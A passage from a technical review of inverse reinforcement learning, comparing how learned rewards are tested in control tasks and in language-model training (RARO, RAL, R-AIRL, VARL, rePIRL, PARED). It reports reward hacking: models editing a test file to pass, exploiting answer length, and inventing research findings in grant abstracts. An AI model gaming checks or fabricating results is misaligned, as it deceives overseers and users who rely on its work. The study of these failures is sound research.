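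The evidence on the quality of PIRO's rewards comes from a grid world and from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with added wind. The wind changes the dynamics but not the goal, so this is a test of transfer, but probably a mild one because wind usually changes each next state only a little. PIRO's imitation results come from a benchmark that includes neither task. Its high locomotion scores are evidence about its policies, and it is an open question whether the rewards learned on those locomotion tasks could train a new agent.

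### Rewards taken from diffusion policies

LFIRL produces a reward but no policy, so Chen and colleagues tested the reward by training a soft actor-critic agent on it in three mazes and a simulated kitchen and measuring how often the agent succeeded. They report that LFIRL had the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings. However, their plots show LFIRL as a single final score and the other methods as curves over training, so it isn't clear whether the other methods' rewards were also used to train a new agent. Chen and colleagues describe LFIRL's rewards as transferable, but they tested the agents only in the original environments.

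Removing the state-dependent offset, which LFIRL estimates in its second stage, worsened results on every task in that test. The offset doesn't affect how actions rank within a state, so this is good evidence that a new agent needs a reward that does more than rank those actions correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested whether each reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones on the pen task and on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Good and bad trajectories were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. An offline version of ML-IRL was right 42.7% of the time on Push-T. Separating trajectories is a weaker test than retraining, because a reward can rank finished trajectories correctly and still give an untrained agent no guidance.

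They also measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on the same state-action samples. The table gives Pearson's coefficient, which compares the values, and Spearman's, which compares their order, both averaged over six tasks. DIFO and DRAIL are adversarial methods with a diffusion model in the discriminator, and ValueDICE solves a min-max problem from recorded data.

| Method | Type | Pearson | Spearman |
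|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | Non-adversarial | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | Non-adversarial | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | Adversarial | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ValueDICE | Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DRAIL | Adversarial | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | Non-adversarial | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | Non-adversarial | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | Non-adversarial | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change these correlations, but shaping it can. A method could therefore score badly even if its reward explains the expert perfectly, as the shaped reward does in the two-state example. It could also score well because the way it chooses among equivalent rewards happens to suit the benchmark. EPIC would have been a better measure.

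Ji and colleagues tested the reward from their energy-based policy, EnergyFlow, on two simulated robot tasks: fitting a square nut onto a peg, and passing a hammer between tables with two arms. They trained new soft actor-critic agents for 200,000 steps on different rewards. Agents trained on the raw energy soon stopped improving, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a tendency to stay in familiar states. Subtracting a baseline in each state brought the agents close to the success rate of those trained on a detailed hand-designed reward. Adding a signal for completing the task worked best.

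On the nut task, a new agent succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same as the imitating policy. This result depends on reading the energy at a very low noise level, and success fell to 72.6% at the highest level tested.

The baseline removes the arbitrary offset but adds a bonus equal to the average energy of random actions, which is high wherever the expert's choices are very predictable. Suppose B offers two final actions, the expert picks one of them 99% of the time, and the true soft value of B is zero. If the baseline averages over both actions, the centred reward is 0.693 for L and −0.693 for R, and 2.298 and −2.298 for the two actions in B. Reaching B is then worth 2.308, so a new soft-optimal agent would pick L 97% of the time instead of 80%, even though the environment hasn't changed. On the robot tasks, predictable expert behaviour may well coincide with progress, which would make the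 bonus helpful, but the centred energy would still be a training signal rather than a recovered reward.

Ji and colleagues say that their reward outperforms those of adversarial methods. But the new agents in this experiment used only versions of the energy and of the task's own reward, and the imitation tests did not include GAIL or AIRL as baselines.

### Is non-adversarial training responsible?

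TRIRL and LFIRL are both non-adversarial, and each did best in its own paper's reward tests. But other non-adversarial methods did not do well. NEAR did worse than AIRL on the disabled ant and in the headwind. In LFIRL's comparison, the average Pearson correlation was 0.60 for the five non-adversarial methods and 0.65 for the four adversarial ones. Counting ValueDICE as non-adversarial hardly changes these averages. Several of the non-adversarial methods learned only from recorded data, which may partly explain their weak results, but LFIRL had the same restriction and came first.

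TRIRL had another advantage in the retraining and transfer tests. Diwan and colleagues used a variant whose reward is a weighted sum of features that a network learns from quantities chosen in advance. For a humanoid robot, they suggest using its speed, the height of its torso and the penalty on its actions. A reward for moving forward still applies when a leg stops working or a wind starts blowing, whichever algorithm found the weights. Diwan and colleagues note that choosing such quantities can greatly improve the learned reward, and they count the ability to use them as an advantage over AIRL, which needs the expert's actions. But the demonstrations for these four tasks came from trained agents whose actions were available, so AIRL's g could have used the same features.

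The way TRIRL accumulates its reward may also matter. A new agent begins with clumsy behaviour that AIRL's latest discriminator may not have trained on recently. TRIRL's reward combines classifiers from many stages of training, including early ones that learned to penalise such behaviour. EvIL's improvement from combining several reward models is consistent with this explanation. Non-adversarial training could still help indirectly, since the identification theorems require an accurate fit and TRIRL imitated the expert better than AIRL on three of the four tasks. One could separate these explanations by giving AIRL the same features as TRIRL, averaging its discriminators over the same period, and repeating the retraining test.

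## What happens when these methods train language models?

Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each word in an expert's text. This is behavioural cloning, and it doesn't produce a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often works better for mathematics and programming, but it needs a program that can check each answer. Many tasks, such as writing a grant proposal, have plenty of good examples but no checker. IRL can learn a reward for these tasks from the examples.

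### Text generation as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The next state is the same text with the new token added.

In text generation, the transitions are known and deterministic, so the learner can't treat a lucky outcome as a choice, and the min-max and likelihood objectives agree even on finite data. The learner can also start from any point in a demonstration by copying the text up to that point, whereas FILTER needed a special simulator to do this.

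The problem is still very large, because a prompt's soft value is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Almost every state beyond the first few tokens is new, so the result depends heavily on how the reward model generalises.

The reward is still ambiguous too. Without discounting, adding up the soft Bellman equations along an answer y to a prompt x gives

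total reward of y = ln π_E(y | x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for every answer to x, so under the soft-optimal model, demonstrations determine how much better one complete answer is than another, but not which tokens account for the difference. For example, adding 1 to the reward for opening with "The" and subtracting 1 from the reward for whatever token comes next leaves every answer's total reward unchanged. AIRL tries to remove this ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the state, but for language models this rules out almost nothing because each state contains the action that led to it.

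### Training against a discriminator

Four recent adversarial methods follow GAIL's basic loop, with the language model as the policy. All four update the policy with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which uses one model as both policy and discriminator. The discriminator receives an expert answer and one from the policy, reasons about them, and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAL, which trains a separate discriminator that can be much larger than the model being trained. This discriminator estimates the probability that an answer came from the expert, without reasoning first, and that probability is the reward.

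R-AIRL, from Claudio Fanconi and colleagues' *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also uses the expert's written reasoning. Its discriminator treats the model's own reasoning as a good example if that reasoning reaches the expert's final answer and as a bad example if it reaches a different one. Expert solutions with deliberate errors added also serve as bad examples.

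*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker that tests whether an answer is correct. Its method, VARL, multiplies the checker's pass-or-fail result by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a human demonstration, so a wrong answer gets zero reward even if it looks human-written.

The table compares three of the methods with SFT and with training on a verifiable reward, in per cent.

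| Method | Task | Model size | SFT | Learned reward | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Countdown | 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | DeepMath | 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| R-AIRL | School mathematics | 7 billion | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL | Mixed exam questions | 8 billion | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| RAL | Four-digit multiplication | 0.6 billion | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
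| RAL | Countdown-Code | 1.7 billion | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| RAL | Molecular formulas | 8 billion | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in Countdown-Code it writes the solution into a program. The Countdown-Code scores include partial credit for well-formed answers that fail.

Learned rewards usually beat SFT. The version of R-AIRL that gives one score at the end of each answer beat it in seven of nine combinations of model and task. RAL was the only one of the three methods to match verifiable rewards, but it used discriminators of 4 and 32 billion parameters to train models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion. With a discriminator the same size as the model, RAL scored only 71.8% on Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the baselines, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training.

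A discriminator is better suited to tasks with one right answer than to the 80/20 choice between L and R, where its signal disappears once the learner matches the expert. If the expert always picks L and the learner picks it 99% of the time, the best discriminator still gives L a score of 0.503 and R a score of zero. The reward therefore still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as long as the learner makes mistakes, which may help explain why RAL does so well at multiplication.

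RARO still improved on SFT in poetry, which has no single right answer. GPT-5 chose the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem over the human original 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT.

With VARL, which adds a discriminator to a checker, accuracy on a bug-fixing task rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. A model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the code from scratch.

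Damani and colleagues also used a version of Countdown-Code in which the model could cheat by editing the test file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of answers. Models trained with SFT and then on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

The discriminator gives cheating a low score once the model cheats often. About 10% of the demonstrations contained the cheat. If 90% of the model's passing answers contained it, the best discriminator would give cheating a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and honest answers 0.9. Exact imitation would still leave about 10% cheating, so VARL did better than its theory predicts. Perhaps the model stopped trying the cheat while its score was low and didn't rediscover it.

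### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

All four teams added safeguards against unstable training. The table lists the main ones and what happened when the researchers removed them. A dash means the main published comparisons don't test that safeguard separately.

| Safeguard | Methods | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old answers to the discriminator | All four | RARO's DeepMath accuracy falls from 41.3% to 35.4% |
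| Reasoning before the verdict | RARO | 35.9% |
| Comparing two answers instead of judging one | RARO | 36.9% |
| Allowing a tie | RARO | 38.6% |
| Labelling examples by agreement with the expert's answer | R-AIRL | Accuracy on school mathematics falls from 56% to 31% |
| Clipping extreme rewards | R-AIRL | No clear change |
| Three discriminator steps per policy step | R-AIRL | — |
| Giving the discriminator summaries instead of full stories | VARL | Lower reward and unstable answer length |
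| Skipping updates when the discriminator is too accurate | VARL, RAL | — |
| Averaging the discriminator's weights over time | RAL | — |

The RARO scores are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The choice of test questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Removing either replay or reasoning lowers the score by about twice that, but the drop from removing ties could easily be chance.

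The training curves give clearer evidence. Without replay, the policy cycled through tricks that the discriminator had forgotten, and the discriminator's reward oscillated severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the discriminator labeled every pair a tie. Without reasoning, it also always chose a tie, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

RAL's discriminator works without reasoning, possibly because RAL uses a probability as the reward, which can differ between two answers that would get the same verdict. The tasks and discriminator sizes also differ, so Cai and colleagues' result doesn't show that every discriminator needs to reason.

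R-AIRL's most important safeguard is the answer-agreement rule. Without it, the discriminator can learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18 without the rule, 0.47 with it, and 0.54 when the researchers also added deliberate errors to expert solutions. But if the expert is right, agreeing with its final answer is the same as being correct. The rule therefore works much like a correctness checker on these tasks, although Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as needing no external one.

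Scoring every token made R-AIRL less stable. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% accuracy with one score per answer, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to discriminator errors, which make token-level rewards noisier. In some runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy did not.

VARL had a similar problem with style. When its discriminator received full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's answers grew and shrank during training. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead removed much of the information about length.

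The safeguards reduce instability but do not eliminate it. RARO's rewards still oscillated on poetry with all of them in place, though its validation score rose overall. RAL's performance on grant proposals repeatedly dropped and recovered. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering effort made adversarial training more stable but left some instability.

### Fitting the reward by likelihood

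Non-adversarial methods have a shorter record with language models. In 2024, Jiaxiang Li and colleagues used maximum likelihood to learn a reward and a policy together from fine-tuning data, and Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn's value-based approach to text. In 2025, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar surveyed the use of IRL in language-model training.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) continues the likelihood approach with an algorithm that alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. In practice the algorithm looks much like an adversarial method, because the reward step separates expert text from the model's own and the policy step makes the model's text more like the expert's.

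RARO makes the boundary even less clear, because Cai and colleagues derive it from the likelihood. If β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The likelihood gradient then compares expert answers with answers from this best policy. RARO instead compares them with answers from the current policy. Suppose the reference model picks L and R equally often. With RARO's β of 0.001, an expert who picks L 80% of the time corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.0014, and a difference of 0.01 would raise the odds of L to about 22,000 to 1. The discriminator's scores range from 0 to 1, so the current policy is unlikely to be close to the best policy for them. The derivation also covers only a discriminator that judges one answer at a time, whereas RARO's compares two answers and allows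 ties.

rePIRL tries to correct for a policy that lags behind the reward. It weights each sampled answer by exp(total reward) divided by the probability that the current policy gives to the answer. In an earlier example, the reward difference between L and R was 0.6 and the learner picked L 60% of the time, which made the reward gradient 30% too large. The weights are exp(0.6) / 0.6 = 3.04 for L and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for R. Weighting the sample raises L's share to 64.6%, which is the soft-optimal share, so the gradient is exactly right.

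The correction becomes less reliable for long answers. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logarithm of an answer's weight. The total noise then has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and one or two answers would dominate a typical batch. Wu and colleagues normalise the weights within each batch, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't solve this problem.

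Wu and colleagues describe rePIRL as learning from expert trajectories alone, but their printed algorithm also requires an outcome reward, because it calculates the weights for answers whose outcome reward is zero. With models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, they report better results on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks than earlier methods for learning step-by-step rewards.

None of the experiments described here compares the two families under equal conditions. The adversarial papers use SFT, preference training and verifiable rewards as their main baselines, while rePIRL's baselines are other ways of learning step-by-step rewards. Results on similar tasks aren't directly comparable across papers either, because the models, demonstrations and amounts of training differ.

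The nearest substitute for likelihood-based IRL is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Wu and colleagues fit into their likelihood framework under extra assumptions. DPO trains on pairs of answers, and here it treats the expert's answer as better than the model's. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best of three rounds of DPO scored 36.9% on DeepMath, compared with 57.5% for RARO. This is weak evidence against likelihood-based IRL, because DPO doesn't fit an explicit reward and, in this experiment, generated new answers only once per round.

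### Can the reward be reused?

VARL and RAL use the discriminator to train a single model. Bou and colleagues note that the discriminator is no longer needed after training, but they compared RAL's reward with the hidden objective during training. Answers with smaller numerical errors tended to receive higher rewards, especially with larger discriminators, so the reward reflected more than whether an answer was right or wrong.

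RARO's discriminator can also compare sampled answers in a knockout tournament, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% with one answer to 68.4% with 16.

Fanconi and colleagues tested reuse more widely. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. Frozen rewards also helped to select answers from a different model in all 18 combinations, including on tasks the rewards had not been trained on.

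Another experiment tested whether R-AIRL's reward could locate mistakes by changing one number or operator in a correct solution and finding the largest drop in reward. In the best case, the drop was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. But the discriminator had been trained on similar artificial errors, so the result is weaker evidence that the reward can locate mistakes models make on their own.

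Choosing among existing answers is an easier test of a learned reward than training a new model with it. Picking the best of 16 answers shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84. Reinforcement learning can shift it much further and find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Wu and colleagues come closest to a retraining test. They use rePIRL's learned reward for further training at test time and report that it matches verifiable rewards there.

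In Kim and colleagues' language-model experiment, the model solves arithmetic problems with a chain of one to five tool calls. They test the learned reward directly by using it to score both the optimal answer and a slightly worse one, to see whether it can identify the better answer even when the demonstrators are imperfect.

### Can the reward be inspected?

A reward that people can read would help them check or specify a model's goals. RARO's discriminator writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a compact, stable set of criteria from them. They add that the discriminator may prefer very different answers at different points in training. A frozen copy therefore reflects its preferences at only one of those points.

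Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, design the reward to be readable. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. A simple classifier, whose weights anyone can read, learns how the expert's answers differ from the model's using 44 terms: the features, their squares and their products.

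After SFT on 4,000 demonstrations, PARED's answers beat the original model's in 85.8% of comparisons that did not end in a tie, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone and 82.0% for SFT followed by DPO. Rewarding only helpfulness and harmlessness after SFT gave 73.8%, so the learned weights helped. PARED can also learn different rewards for adults and children from separate sets of demonstrations.

The weights still need careful interpretation because they describe how the expert differs from the current model. Suppose the expert's answers average 200 tokens and the model's average 300. The classifier will favour shorter answers until the model also averages 200, and then length will lose its weight even if the expert still cares about it just as much. Because the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, the weights reflect how GPT-5.1 writes for adults and children, which may not be what those audiences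 want. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still exploit a reward built from a few readable features, and they identify length as one way to do so.

RAL's grant proposals show how a reward based on resemblance can leave out something important. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants, given only a title. Biomedical experts compared each abstract with a real one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. The rate was 44% for the same model before training, but the difference could be due to chance. For the leading commercial models tested, it was between 21% and 37%.

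As training went on, the abstracts began to include preliminary findings that supported their hypotheses. The model had no research results to draw on, so it must have invented them. This could earn a higher reward because real abstracts often report such findings and the discriminator could not check whether they were true. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the model and the discriminator.
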